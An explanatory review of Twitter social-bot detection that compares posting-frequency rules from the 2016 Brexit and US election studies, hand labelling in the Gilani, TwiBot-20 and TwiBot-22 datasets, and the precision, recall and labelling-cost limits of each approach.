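# Detecting social bots on Twitter: posting-frequency rules, human labelling and machine-learning classifiers, and their limits at scale

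## What a social bot is and how a bot detector is judged

A social bot is a social media account that software controls, wholly or partly. The software can post messages, share other people's posts, "like" them, follow accounts and reply to users. Some bots publish storm warnings, while others push a political slogan, promote a stock or inflate a celebrity's follower count. Researchers look for bots to measure how much of an online debate comes from them and to remove them from data meant to describe people.

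Most of this research concerns Twitter, which became X in July 2023. Twitter let programmers run automated accounts through its API (application programming interface), which programs use to send and fetch the platform's data. For years, researchers could also use the API to collect public data for free. Facebook offered nothing comparable. As Gorwa and Guilbeault noted in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (2018), almost every study of bot activity therefore examined Twitter.

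### Competing definitions

The definition above requires only that an account be automated. *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same condition, and a Twitter company blog post (2020) defined a bot as "an automated account — nothing more or less". Definitions based on automation still differ in how much of it they require. *Twitter Spam and False Accounts Prevalence, Detection and Characterization* (Ferrara, 2022) requires that software control the account "predominantly or completely", which would exclude someone who automates one post in five.

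Other authors add conditions. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers and found some that required a bot to imitate a human and others that defined it as an adversary. They proposed sorting bots by intent (malicious, neutral or benign) and, separately, by whether they pass themselves off as human. For example, a spam account that posts the same advertisement a hundred times is malicious even though it fools nobody, while an account that posts jokes and says in its profile that it is a program is harmless.

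Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), critics of the field, have the narrowest definition of a social bot in use. In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, they reserve the term for accounts that run automatically, pretend to be human and serve a malicious operator who wants to sway public opinion. At the other extreme, the public tool Bot Sentinel looks for "inauthentic" accounts. Varol (2022) points out in *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?* that this definition includes people who deceive their followers without automation.

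So two studies can classify the same account differently because they define "bot" differently. A newspaper, for example, might use software to tweet every new headline while an editor occasionally answers a reader. Its account is a bot under the broad definition because it is partly automated, but not under the narrow one, because it neither disguises itself nor manipulates anyone. According to Cresci and colleagues, Gallwitz and Kreil labelled as human some accounts that automatically posted news-agency headlines, and others that used an app to copy posts from another platform. A detector built to find any automation will flag those accounts, and a tester using the narrow definition will count the flags as errors.

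Cresci and colleagues call this an unfair test. Two of them develop Botometer, the detector that Gallwitz and Kreil examined, so they have a stake in the argument, but their logic is sound. It is only a partial defence, though, because an account with no automation is not a bot by Cresci and colleagues' own definition, and flagging one is a mistake no matter who evaluates the detector.

### Trolls, fake followers, cyborgs and declared bots

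A troll, in this literature, is a person who posts under a false identity to stir up or steer a debate, often for pay. Gorwa and Guilbeault prefer "sockpuppet" for any fake identity that a human runs by hand. The best-known example is the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company near St Petersburg that reportedly employed hundreds of paid bloggers. Journalists covering the 2016 US election wrote of "Russian trolls" and "Russian bots" as if the two were the same. Detecting them requires different evidence, because a method that looks for signs of software won't necessarily find accounts that people run by hand. Coordination doesn't prove automation either, since coordinated accounts may be run by programs, people or both.

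Fake followers are accounts used to make somebody look popular. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, found them on sale for as little as $12 per thousand and treats them as a simple type of automated account. A fake follower only has to follow other accounts. If it never tweets, no rule that flags frequent tweeting can catch it.

Partly automated accounts, or "cyborgs", are the hardest to classify. They are usually described as bot-assisted humans or human-assisted bots, but nobody has settled how much assistance makes an account a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether a person who schedules tweets with TweetDeck, a popular tool for managing accounts, is a cyborg, and whether the BBC is one when its account tweets automatically under occasional human supervision. Neither account fits well under a yes-or-no bot label.

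Declared bots are easier to identify. In February 2022 Twitter introduced a label that marks an account as automated and links it to the human-run account responsible for it. X's *About automated account labels* gives disaster early-warning systems and bots that help people find vaccine appointments as examples; weather updates are another common use. The operator has to switch the label on, and one who wants to deceive can leave it off, so an account without the label may still be a bot.

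### What an outsider can see

Researchers outside Twitter have to infer automation from an account's public data. Twitter's *Privacy Policy* in June 2018 listed as public an account's profile, creation date, language, time zone, followers, accounts followed, likes and tweets, along with the date, time and application used to send each tweet. Researchers can use this data to calculate the number of tweets per day, the gaps between them, the share that are retweets (other people's tweets passed on) and the ratio of followers to accounts followed. The application's name can be a sign of automation, but many people also use scheduling tools.

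Only Twitter received the rest: the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the browser and operating system, the device's identifiers, the mobile carrier, the email address or phone number behind the account, and the log-in records. If one computer logged in to two hundred accounts in turn, Twitter could notice, but an outsider would see two hundred profiles with different names and photographs. Gorwa and Guilbeault warn that a careful operator can disguise an IP address, so even the private data is not proof.

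In its 2020 post, Twitter used this gap to criticise outside detection tools, calling judgements from public details "an extremely limited approach". It argued that an account without a photograph may belong to a dissident, and that a hundred tweets a day about the Super Bowl may come from a football fan. Twitter had a commercial reason to play down talk of bots, and outsiders could not inspect its private evidence. Still, the examples are fair, and a crude detector will mistake people like these for bots.

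Varol describes two ways of collecting Twitter accounts through the API, and both miss groups of bots that never tweet and follow only each other. A researcher can record a stream of public tweets, about 1% of them with ordinary access and nearly 10% with special access, and list the accounts that posted them, but this misses accounts that never tweet. Or the researcher can move from account to account along the follow links, which finds silent accounts but misses any group that follows only its own members.

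Which account data is public has changed since. Free access to the API ended in 2023, but in November 2025 X began showing a panel called "About this account". According to Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025), it displays the country where an account is based and its changes of username, neither of which X had disclosed before. Indicator, a publication for online investigators, adds that the panel shows how the account connects, for instance through the web or a particular country's app store. The country can be wrong. Fortune (2025) reported that the panel placed the American YouTuber Hank Green in Japan, and noted that a VPN, which routes a connection through another place, can also make the country wrong. Even a correct country doesn't establish whether a person or a program is posting.

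### Three ways of looking for bots

The simplest method is a heuristic, a fixed rule such as "count any account with more than 50 tweets a day as a bot". It needs little data, and anyone can repeat it. Yang, Varol and colleagues (2024), in *Social Bots*, consider such rules easy to apply but hard to generalise to bots that behave differently. The results also depend heavily on the threshold the researcher picks, and there is seldom a strong reason to choose 50 rather than 40 or 100.

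In annotation, people read each account's tweets, look at its profile and when it posts, and label it bot or human. Cresci and colleagues recommend that several annotators judge each account independently, using published criteria. Annotators can notice things no rule anticipates, such as a joke that fits the conversation, but they are slow. At two minutes an account, one person would need nearly seventeen years of full-time work to label a million accounts.

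The most common method is a supervised classifier, a program that learns from labelled accounts how to label new ones. The researcher first turns each account into a list of features, such as its follower count and the average time between its tweets. A learning procedure then searches the labelled examples for combinations of features that separate bots from humans. Many detectors use a random forest, which is a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions ("more than 500 followers?", "more than half retweets?") that ends in a vote for bot or human. In the simplest design, the bot score is the share of trees that vote "bot", so 70 votes out of 100 give a score of 0.7. Yang and colleagues found that users of Botometer commonly interpreted such scores as probabilities, but a score of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the accounts with that score are bots. To classify accounts,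 the researcher chooses a threshold and counts every account that scores above it as a bot.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

The results of any detection method go into the same kind of table. In this invented example, a detector has examined 100 accounts, 10 of which are bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bots | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Humans | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

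The nine humans among the flagged accounts are false positives. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are bots, here 8 out of 17, or 47%. Recall is the share of bots that the detector flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. If the researcher raises the threshold, the detector flags fewer accounts, which usually improves precision and either lowers recall or leaves it unchanged.

Plain accuracy, the share of all accounts labelled correctly, is 89% in this example. A detector that labels every account human would have a higher accuracy, 90%, while finding no bots. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of bots labelled correctly (80%) and the share of humans labelled correctly (90%). It is 85% for the detector in this example and 50% for the one that labels every account human.

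All of these figures depend on a threshold, but the AUC (area under the curve) does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bot gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human. Ten bots and 90 humans make 900 possible pairs, and if the bot has the higher score in 828 of them, with no ties, the AUC is 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Since the AUC describes only the ranking, a detector with a high AUC can still produce many false positives at the chosen threshold.

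The base rate is the share of bots among all the accounts examined, 10% here. If bots are rarer in real use than they were in the test, a larger share of the accounts a detector flags will be human.

To fill in the table, someone has to know which ten accounts are the bots. Researchers call the labels they take as correct the ground truth, but for Twitter accounts these labels can rarely be confirmed. Operators of deceptive bots don't admit to running them, and Twitter holds the most telling evidence. Cresci writes that in most cases the labels are the judgements of people who looked at the accounts, using differing definitions of a bot. A detector that agrees with those labels 95% of the time has therefore reproduced the annotators' judgements, including their mistakes.

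Researchers can get more reliable labels by collecting bots that declare themselves or by buying fake followers from a vendor. But these bots were easy to get, so success with them is weak evidence of generalisation, that is, how well a detector works on accounts unlike those it learned from. Researchers also can't draw a random sample of all the bots on Twitter to test against. Cresci and colleagues argue that nobody knows how many networks of bots exist or what the undiscovered ones look like.

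This makes some measures much harder to trust than others. A researcher who has flagged a thousand accounts can inspect a sample by hand and roughly estimate precision, though the estimate depends on the inspectors' skill and how they define a bot. Measuring recall across the whole platform would require counting the bots that the detector missed.

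## Posting-frequency rules in studies of the 2016 Brexit and US votes

Two research teams collected tweets about the referendum of 23 June 2016, in which Britain voted to leave the European Union, and estimated how many came from bots. Both used heuristics based largely on how often an account tweeted, but one team set its limit at 50 tweets a day and the other at 10. Their estimates were similar, at 14% and 12.4% of tweets, but the two systems can easily disagree about whether a particular account is a bot.

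### Fifty tweets a day

For *Bots, #StrongerIn, and #Brexit*, Howard and Kollanyi (2016) collected more than 1.5 million tweets from 313,832 accounts between 5 and 12 June 2016. They tracked hashtags that favoured leaving (such as #voteleave), favoured remaining (such as #strongerin) or were neutral (such as #euref).

The authors defined "heavy automation" as at least 50 tweets a day, which they converted into 350 or more over the collection period. The rule therefore tests an average, so an account could reach 350 by tweeting steadily all week or heavily for two days. Accounts that met this threshold sent 179,083 of the 1,278,410 tweets in the study's table, or 14%. Their share was about the same for tweets that used only Leave hashtags (14.7%) or only Remain hashtags (15.1%). It was much lower for neutral hashtags (5.7%) and highest for tweets that mixed all three kinds (33.3%).

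Howard and Kollanyi also counted tweets from accounts that openly called themselves bots. There were 1,531 of these, which is 0.12% of the total. (The table gives 0.8%, which does not fit its own counts.)

In the same study, less than 1% of the accounts produced almost a third of the tweets. These were the nearly 2,000 accounts that tweeted 100 or more times in the week, or about 14 times a day. The authors wrote that most of them were not bots.

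The researchers also acknowledged weaknesses in the 50-a-day rule. Very active people might reach the limit, especially by retweeting whatever appears in their feed, and some bots lie dormant or tweet only occasionally. The rule could also undercount activity because the collection held only tweets that matched the chosen hashtags. An account that tweeted 200 times a day, ten of them about the referendum, would count as tweeting ten times a day.

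Howard and Kollanyi looked closely at the ten most active accounts to see what kinds of accounts met the rule. They were almost certain that seven were bots. Two more seemed to be bots with a little human help, and the last belonged to the UK Independence Party and was probably partly automated. The most active account on each side, @ivoteLeave and @ivotestay, only retweeted its own side's messages. This is decent evidence about extremely active accounts, but not about an account with 55 tweets a day, where a mistake is much more likely.

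The same researchers applied the rule to the US presidential election that November in *Bots and Automation over Twitter during the U.S. Election* (Kollanyi, Howard and Woolley, 2016). They collected tweets for nine days and raised the limit to 450, which kept it at 50 a day. Only 4,160 of 3.7 million accounts passed it, about 0.11%, but they sent 17.9% of the 18.9 million tweets, an average of roughly 90 a day per account. The researchers again thought that some of these accounts were probably not bots. They did not explain in either study why they set the limit at 50 a day.

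### Four signs on more than half of an account's days

Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera (2021), in *Social media, sentiment and public opinions*, wanted to know whether tweets from bots led people to tweet more, so they had to sort every account into one group or the other. They collected tweets containing the word "Brexit" from 24 May to 23 July 2016. Their rules look at one account on one day and flag it as a potential bot if it shows any of four signs:

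- an unusually large number of tweets that day, with the limit at 10;
- at least five tweets between midnight and 6 am, British Summer Time;
- three or more tweets with the same text;
- a creation date on or after 20 February 2016, when the government announced the referendum, together with a high average number of tweets a day, again with the limit at 10.

An account is classified as a bot if the rules flag it on more than half of its days, and as human otherwise. This second step prevents one unusual day from making a person count as a bot, so someone who posts 30 tweets on the night of the count and three a day for the rest of the summer is still classified as human. The paper does not specify whether an account's "days" include those on which it did not tweet. If only days with tweets count, a person who tweeted about Brexit twelve times on a single day and never on any other would be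 classified as a bot.

Some accounts in the study are very hard to explain as human users. @gopolympics1 was created on 20 June 2016 and had sent more than 14,700 tweets within ten days. Just before 1 am on 1 July, it posted one headline about Boris Johnson ten times in 13 seconds. The account shows all four signs, and Twitter later suspended it.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues based their limit of 10 tweets a day on earlier research in which humans averaged about two tweets a day, with a standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) of about two. Ten tweets is four standard deviations above that average (2 + 4 × 2 = 10), which seems a very safe margin.

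The limit of 10 tweets a day for "normal human activity" was based on *Tweets as impact indicators* (Haustein, Bowman and colleagues, 2014), which studied 51 accounts that tweeted links to scientific papers on the arXiv repository. Only four were run by people who picked out papers they found interesting, and three of those four had stopped tweeting by June 2014. The figure used in an argument about Brexit therefore comes from four people who recommended scientific papers. The other 47 accounts were automatic feeds. The 43 that posted every new paper in a subject averaged 4.6 tweets a day, and the four that posted papers on a chosen topic averaged 7.1. Both averages are below 10, so the limit would miss the typical bot in that study.

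Gorodnichenko and colleagues reported that, by these rules, bots made up 0.24% of the accounts in the Brexit sample and sent 12.4% of the tweets. The US election figures were 0.2% and 8%. The counts in the paper's Brexit tables give lower shares: 850 bots among 587,729 accounts (0.14%) and 178,601 bot tweets among about 2.28 million (7.8%). The tables may cover a smaller set of tweets than the text does, but the authors do not explain the difference.

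With either set of numbers, the two Brexit studies counted different accounts. The average bot in the later study sent about 31 tweets a day in the sample, well below Howard and Kollanyi's threshold of 50. The similarity between 14% and 12.4% therefore only weakly supports either figure.

### How well the checks support the labels

Gorodnichenko and colleagues tested their labels in four ways, more than Howard and Kollanyi did. In the Brexit sample, their labels agreed with those of Botometer, the supervised classifier, on 90% of accounts.

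High agreement between the posting-frequency rules and Botometer is easy to get because almost every account in the sample is labelled human. Suppose the comparison covered 100,000 accounts, with bots at the reported rate. The rules would label 240 accounts as bots, and 90% agreement would mean that the two methods differed on 10,000 accounts. Even if Botometer labelled all 240 of those bots as human, the other 9,760 disagreements would be accounts that only Botometer labelled as bots, at least 40 times as many as the rules found. Labelling every account human would have agreed with Botometer about as often as the rules did, and plain accuracy has the same weakness.

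A more useful figure would be the share of the rules' bots that Botometer also called bots. The authors do not give it.

They next checked which accounts had since disappeared. Half of the accounts labelled as bots had gone, because Twitter had suspended or removed them or their owners had closed them, compared with around 20% in two random samples of the accounts labelled as human. This is better evidence, since it compares the two groups directly, and it suggests that the rules picked out unusual accounts. But disappearance can't be treated as ground truth, because Twitter also suspends people for abuse, and people close their own accounts. If every missing account had been a bot, the rules would have caught about 425 bots and missed some 117,000 (20% of the 586,879 accounts labelled as human), which is implausible.

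The researchers also found that bots typically sent two or three tweets in a minute when humans sent one. They argue that this difference was not built into the rules, which count tweets by the day. But the difference is hardly independent of the rules, because an account that tweets 30 times a day has many more chances to post twice in the same minute.

Gorodnichenko and colleagues also used football as a check. On 11 June 2016, England and Wales both played in the European Championship. During the matches, the accounts classed as human tweeted much less about Brexit, while those classed as bots tweeted as much as before. The researchers take this as a sign of pre-programmed activity. It could be, but unusually devoted political tweeters or people living outside Britain might also have ignored the football.

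### Three accounts under both systems

The table applies both sets of rules to two invented accounts and one real one.

| Account | Howard and Kollanyi: 350 matching tweets in a week | Gorodnichenko and colleagues: any sign on over half of days |
|---|---|---|
| Journalist with 60 tweets a day, 20 of them about the referendum | Below the limit (140) | Bot |
| Bot with four varied tweets a day, in a network of 10,000 | Below the limit (28) | Human |
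| @2053pam, with about 45 tweets a day | Below the limit (at most 315) | Bot |

The journalist passes the 50-a-day rule only because two thirds of her tweets are about other things. If she covered the referendum full time and 55 of her 60 daily tweets carried a tracked hashtag, both systems would flag her. One real example of such a journalist is Tom Namako, a breaking-news editor at BuzzFeed News. BuzzFeed News compared him with accounts that investigators had identified as automated and described his level of activity as close to a bot's.

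Both systems miss the bot in the network. At four tweets a day, it stays within both volume limits and can't send five at night. The rule on identical text compares each account's tweets only with that account's other tweets, so all 10,000 accounts could post the same four messages on the same day without breaking it. Together they would send 280,000 tweets in a week, more than all the "heavily automated" accounts in Howard and Kollanyi's table combined.

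Gorodnichenko and colleagues themselves chose the third account, @2053pam, as an example of a bot. It was created in August 2010 and had sent more than 93,800 tweets by 23 May 2016, about 45 a day on all subjects. At that rate it would send 315 tweets in a week, which falls short of the limit of 350 even if every tweet carried a tracked hashtag.

The paper reproduces 38 of the account's tweets from 24 May, far more than 10, so the volume rule flags that day. None of the other signs appears in these tweets. The account was nearly six years old, no two of the tweets have the same text, and all 38 were posted between 9:31 am and 4:47 pm. Thirty-five are retweets, mostly in favour of leaving the EU, and one of the other three looks like part of a conversation about Nigel Farage's salary. Either a program or a keen Leave supporter posting by hand could have produced them. Twitter later suspended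 the account, but that doesn't establish whether it was automated.

Cases like this affect both the bot count and the findings about how people responded to bots. The authors estimated that each new tweet from a pro-Leave bot was followed almost immediately by about two tweets from pro-Leave humans. If many of the "bots" were enthusiastic campaigners, part of that result describes people responding to other people.

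### Why fixed rules struggle with varied bots

A rule that looks for one kind of behaviour misses bots that behave differently. The table's network of accounts that rarely post is invented, but researchers have found much larger real ones. Echeverria and Zhou (2017), in *Discovery, Retrieval, and Analysis of the 'Star Wars' Botnet in Twitter*, identified 356,957 bots that tweeted random quotations from Star Wars novels. None had ever sent more than 11 tweets, but together they had sent 2.4 million.

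Echeverria and Zhou discovered the bots by accident while mapping the locations attached to tweets. The map showed two perfect rectangles of tweets, one over North America and one over Europe, which covered seas and deserts as well as cities. The bots had been adding random coordinates to their tweets, presumably to look more real. They had been on Twitter since 2013, and no rule based on tweets per day would have detected them.

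In *Discovery of the Twitter Bursty Botnet* (2017), Echeverria, Besel and Zhou then found a network of more than 500,000 bots that averaged 4.74 tweets each. The bots posted almost all of these tweets within two minutes of the account's creation, then stopped permanently. The two networks show that operators build networks of this kind on a very large scale, but neither took part in the 2016 campaigns, so they do not prove that the Brexit studies missed anything.

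Thresholds are also hard to transfer from one topic to another. Thieltges, Papakyriakopoulos and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of Social Bots in the Iran-Debate on Twitter*, considered a fixed limit of 50 tweets a day arbitrary and tried to calculate one from their own data, 899,745 tweets that mentioned Iran over 24 hours at the end of 2017. A standard statistical test for outliers gave a limit of 54 tweets a day. Taking the most active 5% of users gave 165, and they chose this higher limit to reduce errors. The second method assumes in advance, as they acknowledge, that the most active 5% are bots, so it would flag 5% of users even in a debate with no bots.

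DFRLab's *#BotSpot* (2017), a guide from a group that investigates online disinformation, treats 72 tweets a day (one every ten minutes for twelve hours) as suspicious and more than 144 as highly suspicious. An account that posts 60 tweets a day would therefore be classed as a bot under a limit of 10 and as heavily automated under a limit of 50 or 54, but it would not be flagged under a limit of 72 or 165.

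The effect of a 50-tweet-a-day limit depends on which tweets are counted. First Draft's *Reporting on a new age of digital astroturfing*, an analysis of the 2017 British general election, applied the limit to all of an account's tweets. Almost 7% of a sample of accounts that had mentioned Jeremy Corbyn exceeded it, as did more than 10% of those that had mentioned Theresa May. In the US election study, which counted only tweets with election hashtags, the figure was 0.11%. The samples differ in other ways too, but counting all tweets will always flag at least as many accounts in the same sample as counting tweets on one topic.

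Time-of-day rules have a similar problem, because midnight to 6 am in London is 7 pm to 1 am in New York. The Brexit sample included English-language tweets from anywhere, so an American who posted five tweets about Brexit every evening would look like a bot posting through the night.

Researchers can use several rules together, but they have to decide how to combine them. Suppose that four rules each catch half of the bots and wrongly flag 2% of humans, that their mistakes are unrelated, and that they are applied to 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are bots. If breaking any one rule is enough for an account to be flagged, the rules catch about 940 bots but also flag nearly 7,700 humans, so only 11% of the flagged accounts are bots. If an account must break all four, the rules flag practically no humans but catch only about 60 bots.

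The Iran study shows how much this choice can matter in practice. Thieltges and colleagues used four rules:

- the tweet came from one of 97 suspicious applications;
- the account had more than 100 followers and followed about as many accounts as followed it;
- the account tweeted more than 165 times a day;
- the text duplicated another tweet without being marked as a retweet.

At least one rule applied to 13.12% of the tweets, which the study called "suspicious". It counted tweets as coming from bots only if two or more rules applied, which was true of 1.12%. Requiring two rules instead of one cut the estimate by more than nine tenths. The study also removed verified accounts from the bot group, since news organisations often automate their tweets and post frequently.

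Requiring two signs doesn't remove all the doubtful cases. Of the 20 most active accounts that the authors classified as bots, 12 were posting through Twitter's own phone apps or website. Several had almost equal numbers of followers and accounts followed, such as one with 10,571 and 10,559. One would expect high volume and balanced numbers from a bot in a network whose members follow each other, but a political activist who follows back everyone who follows her will have them too.

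Gorodnichenko and colleagues counted any one of their four signs as enough, and relied on the more-than-half-of-days condition to limit false positives. They also tried requiring all four signs on most days, and reported similar results in their statistical analysis. But this stricter version could not label any account created before February 2016 a bot, including @2053pam. The similar results therefore don't show that the two versions found the same bots.

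Bot operators can read a published limit and stay under it. An operator could send nine differently worded tweets a day, all before midnight, without breaking any of the Gorodnichenko rules. Echeverria and colleagues argue that operators have a strong incentive to avoid any feature that researchers have exposed, and they doubt that any general method can catch every type of bot.

The pattern of follower counts that suggests a bot has already changed. Early bots followed many accounts and had few followers, so researchers looked for that imbalance. Twitter then restricted how many accounts a user could follow without having enough followers in return. According to Thieltges and colleagues, most bots got around the restriction by following each other. The older rule would now miss these bots, so Thieltges and colleagues look for accounts with nearly equal numbers of followers and followed accounts.

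### What rules do well

The best argument for a volume limit, which First Draft made in 2017, is that staying under it makes flooding a debate much more expensive, because the operator needs many accounts that each post a little instead of a few that post a lot. Sending 49,000 tweets a day takes 100 accounts at 490 tweets each, 1,000 accounts if each stays just under a limit of 50, and more than 5,000 if the limit is 10. First Draft accepted that the 50-a-day rule sometimes flags journalists but still considered it workable. The Star Wars and Bursty networks suggest that the extra cost does not deter everyone.

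Rules are also transparent. A person whom the 50-a-day rule flags can find out exactly why, a critic can dispute the threshold, and another researcher with the same tweets will get the same result. Much of the criticism in this section is possible only because the researchers published their thresholds and Gorodnichenko and colleagues also published examples of the accounts they flagged.

Some results, such as the finding that very active accounts sent 14% of the referendum tweets in Howard and Kollanyi's table, hold whether programs or people ran the accounts. That may be enough for a researcher who wants to know how far a few accounts dominate a debate, but it is doubtful whether the activity should be called automation.

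Rules can also be very accurate when they describe one known network instead of bots in general. To find the Bursty bots, Echeverria and colleagues looked for accounts that:

- dated from February or March 2012;
- had sent at least three tweets, all in their first hour;
- had posted only from Twitter's mobile website;
- had tweeted mostly links or mentions of other users.

The researchers applied this rule to about 21 million accounts and found more than 500,000 matches. About 300,000 of the network's bots disappeared between September 2015 and September 2016. The researchers checked many of these and found that Twitter had suspended them. The rule would be useless against almost any other network, and they could write it only because they had already noticed the same odd burst of tweets among the Star Wars bots.

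Posting-frequency rules are easy to apply, which matters most with large samples. Once a researcher has collected the tweets, applying a rule only requires counting them, and Kollanyi and colleagues could do this for 3.7 million accounts. Botometer had to look up accounts through an interface that limited the number of requests in a given time. Because of that limit, Gorodnichenko and colleagues could compare their labels with Botometer's only for the Brexit sample, and not for the 873,186 accounts in their US sample.

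## Labelling accounts by hand, from a few thousand to a million

Annotators can notice signs that fixed rules miss, but they work far more slowly. Four students needed a month to label 3,535 accounts. A later team paid crowdworkers to judge about 12,000, and a follow-up project labelled a million, of which people looked at only 1,000.

### Four students and 3,535 accounts

*An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) compares how bots and humans behave. Gilani, Farahbakhsh and colleagues recorded about 65 million tweets from 2.9 million accounts in April 2016. They tried to identify the bots with BotOrNot, an early version of Botometer, but thought its results too inaccurate and recruited four undergraduates to label accounts instead.

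The students used a tool that showed them one Twitter profile after another, along with a summary of the account:

- its creation date and description;
- how often it tweeted, and whether it replied to other users;
- how many likes it received;
- its ratio of followers to accounts followed;
- the applications it had tweeted from during the month.

They also visited each account's page to check its posts and links. All four judged every account, and they discussed disagreements before settling on a final label. They left out suspended accounts and accounts with no activity, so the results exclude fake followers that never post.

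Gilani and colleagues counted an account as a bot if it consistently used automation, whatever the account's purpose. The students labelled 1,525 accounts as bots, including those of CNN, BBC World and National Geographic, and 2,010 as humans. The researchers had grouped the accounts by popularity, and they reported agreement for each group.

| Followers | Accounts labelled | All four students agreed | BotOrNot agreed with the final label |
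|---|---:|---:|---:|
| More than 9 million | 50 | 96% | 46% |
| 900,000 to 1.1 million | 745 | 86% | 59% |
| 90,000 to 110,000 | 1,447 | 81% | 43% |
| 900 to 1,100 | 1,293 | 93% | 44% |

Four people labelling accounts by coin toss would all agree on only 12.5% of them, so the students were clearly responding to something in the profiles. Agreement was lowest for accounts with about 100,000 followers. Gilani and colleagues don't explain why, but perhaps many accounts of that size belong to people who write some of their tweets and schedule the rest.

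In three of the four groups, BotOrNot matched the students' final labels less often than random guessing would have, which is about half the time. The researchers concluded that the tool was inaccurate, but some of the disagreement probably comes from how a bot was defined. According to Yang and colleagues, the first version of Botometer was trained on a collection of spam accounts, which CNN's account doesn't closely resemble.

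### TwiBot-20: five crowdworkers for each account

Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, paid workers on the crowdsourcing platform Appen to judge whether accounts were bots. The researchers started from accounts in politics, business, entertainment and sport, such as Nancy Pelosi's and Amazon's, and moved outwards along follow links. They collected 229,573 accounts and published labels for 11,826 of them.

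The workers had to be active Twitter users and to read guidelines describing five signs of a bot: unoriginal or irrelevant tweets, highly automated activity, links to phishing or advertising, repeated identical tweets, and irrelevant links. Five workers judged each account and could answer "undecided". The researchers mixed in test questions about accounts that were clearly bots or clearly human, and kept a worker's answers only if the worker got more than 80% of these questions right.

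Even so, Feng and colleagues did not consider the workers' answers reliable enough on their own. They decided each label in this order:

1. If Twitter had verified the account, they labelled it human.
2. If at least four of the five workers agreed on "bot" or "human", they used that label.
3. If fewer agreed, they sent the account a direct message with simple questions and judged any reply themselves.
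4. They examined the remaining accounts as a team and discarded any on which they could not reach a consensus.

Labelling verified accounts as human saves work, but verification doesn't show whether a person or a program writes an account's tweets. In 2020, it meant that Twitter had confirmed who owned the account. CNN's verified account is a bot by Gilani and colleagues' definition and a human by the TwiBot-20 rule, so a classifier trained on both datasets could learn from contradictory labels. The rule would be even less useful now, because Twitter began selling verification in late 2022.

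Sending an account a direct message can produce evidence that isn't in its profile, but only if the account answers. Many people ignore messages from strangers, and a bot that uses a language model can now answer simple questions. Feng and colleagues don't report how many labels they settled this way.

If the labels are right, they add to the evidence that posting-frequency rules miss many bots. The accounts labelled as bots had sent fewer tweets in total than those labelled as human. Looking more closely, the researchers found bots that tweeted often for a while and then went quiet for long periods.

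### How long a million accounts would take

The Appen workers made 63,816 judgements in about 33 days, or roughly 1,930 a day. At five judgements per account, they labelled about 390 accounts a day. The table applies this pace, and that of Gilani and colleagues' students (about 118 accounts a day), to larger samples, including the two from the 2016 studies of the Brexit referendum and the US election.

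| Sample | Accounts | At the TwiBot-20 pace | At the four students' pace |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Brexit referendum | 313,832 | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| One million accounts | 1,000,000 | 7 years | 23 years |
| US election | 3.7 million | 26 years | 86 years |

Feng and colleagues would have needed about 78 times as many workers to label a million accounts in 33 days, assuming each worked at the same rate. The total work would still be five million judgements, or about 167,000 hours at two minutes each.

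Feng and colleagues don't report what the workers earned, so estimating the cost means assuming a pay rate. At $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage in 2020, labelling a million accounts would cost about $1.2 million in wages, or $1.21 an account. Each additional cent per judgement would add $50,000.

A research team with a large grant could perhaps afford this once, but new kinds of bots keep appearing, and a detector needs labelled examples of them too. For this reason, Yang and colleagues call collecting new labelled data "overwhelmingly expensive". In a project that took seven years, many of the accounts would also have changed, closed or been abandoned before anyone judged them.

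### TwiBot-22: from 1,000 judgements to a million labels

Several of the same researchers then tried weak supervision, which combines many imperfect automatic labels so that people need to judge only a few accounts. Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *TwiBot-22*, began with the Twitter account of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and collected a million accounts by moving along the follow links. They chose deliberately varied accounts at each step, for instance some with many followers and some with few. They then produced the labels as follows:

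1. They picked 1,000 accounts at random and assigned five researchers to judge each one. The majority decided the label. All 17 researchers who took part belonged to the authors' own group.
2. They set 200 of these accounts aside for testing and trained seven classifiers on the other 800. Three of the classifiers used profile data, such as follower counts and the length of the account's name. The other four were neural networks, and three of those also used the connections between accounts.
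3. They wrote eight fixed rules, based on such things as spam words in tweets and whether Twitter had verified the account.
4. They measured how uncertain each classifier was about every account and threw away its most uncertain 40% of predictions.
5. They combined the remaining predictions and the rules with Snorkel, a program that estimates how far to trust each source. For each account, this gave a probability that it was a bot.
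6. They trained one more neural network on these probabilities and used its output as the final label for all million accounts.

Step 4 measures uncertainty as −(*p* log *p* + *q* log *q*), where *p* and *q* are the classifier's estimates of the probability that the account is a bot and that it is human. The measure is highest, at 0.69, when both are 50%, and falls to 0.20 when either is 95%.

The procedure labelled 139,943 accounts as bots and 860,057 as humans. The labels matched the experts' judgements on 181 of the 200 test accounts (90.5%). With such a small test, the rate for the whole dataset could easily be anywhere from 86% to 94%.

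If the test accounts had the same mix of humans and bots as the final labels, labelling every account human would score about 86%, only about 4.5 points below the score of 90.5%.

At an error rate of 9.5%, about 95,000 of the million labels would be wrong, which is a lot compared with 140,000 bots. If half of the mistakes were humans labelled as bots and half were the reverse, about a third of the accounts labelled as bots would be human, and the procedure would have missed about a third of the real bots. If most of the mistakes were humans labelled as bots, precision would be even lower.

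Feng and colleagues argue that their labels are better than TwiBot-20's, and compare the 90.5% with an "80% accuracy standard" for the earlier dataset. The comparison is unfair because the 80% was the pass mark for one worker on the test questions, before the earlier team combined five workers' answers and investigated the doubtful accounts. In a more convincing check in the same paper, six researchers judged 500 accounts from each dataset, with three people looking at each account, and agreed with TwiBot-22's labels more often than with TwiBot-20's.

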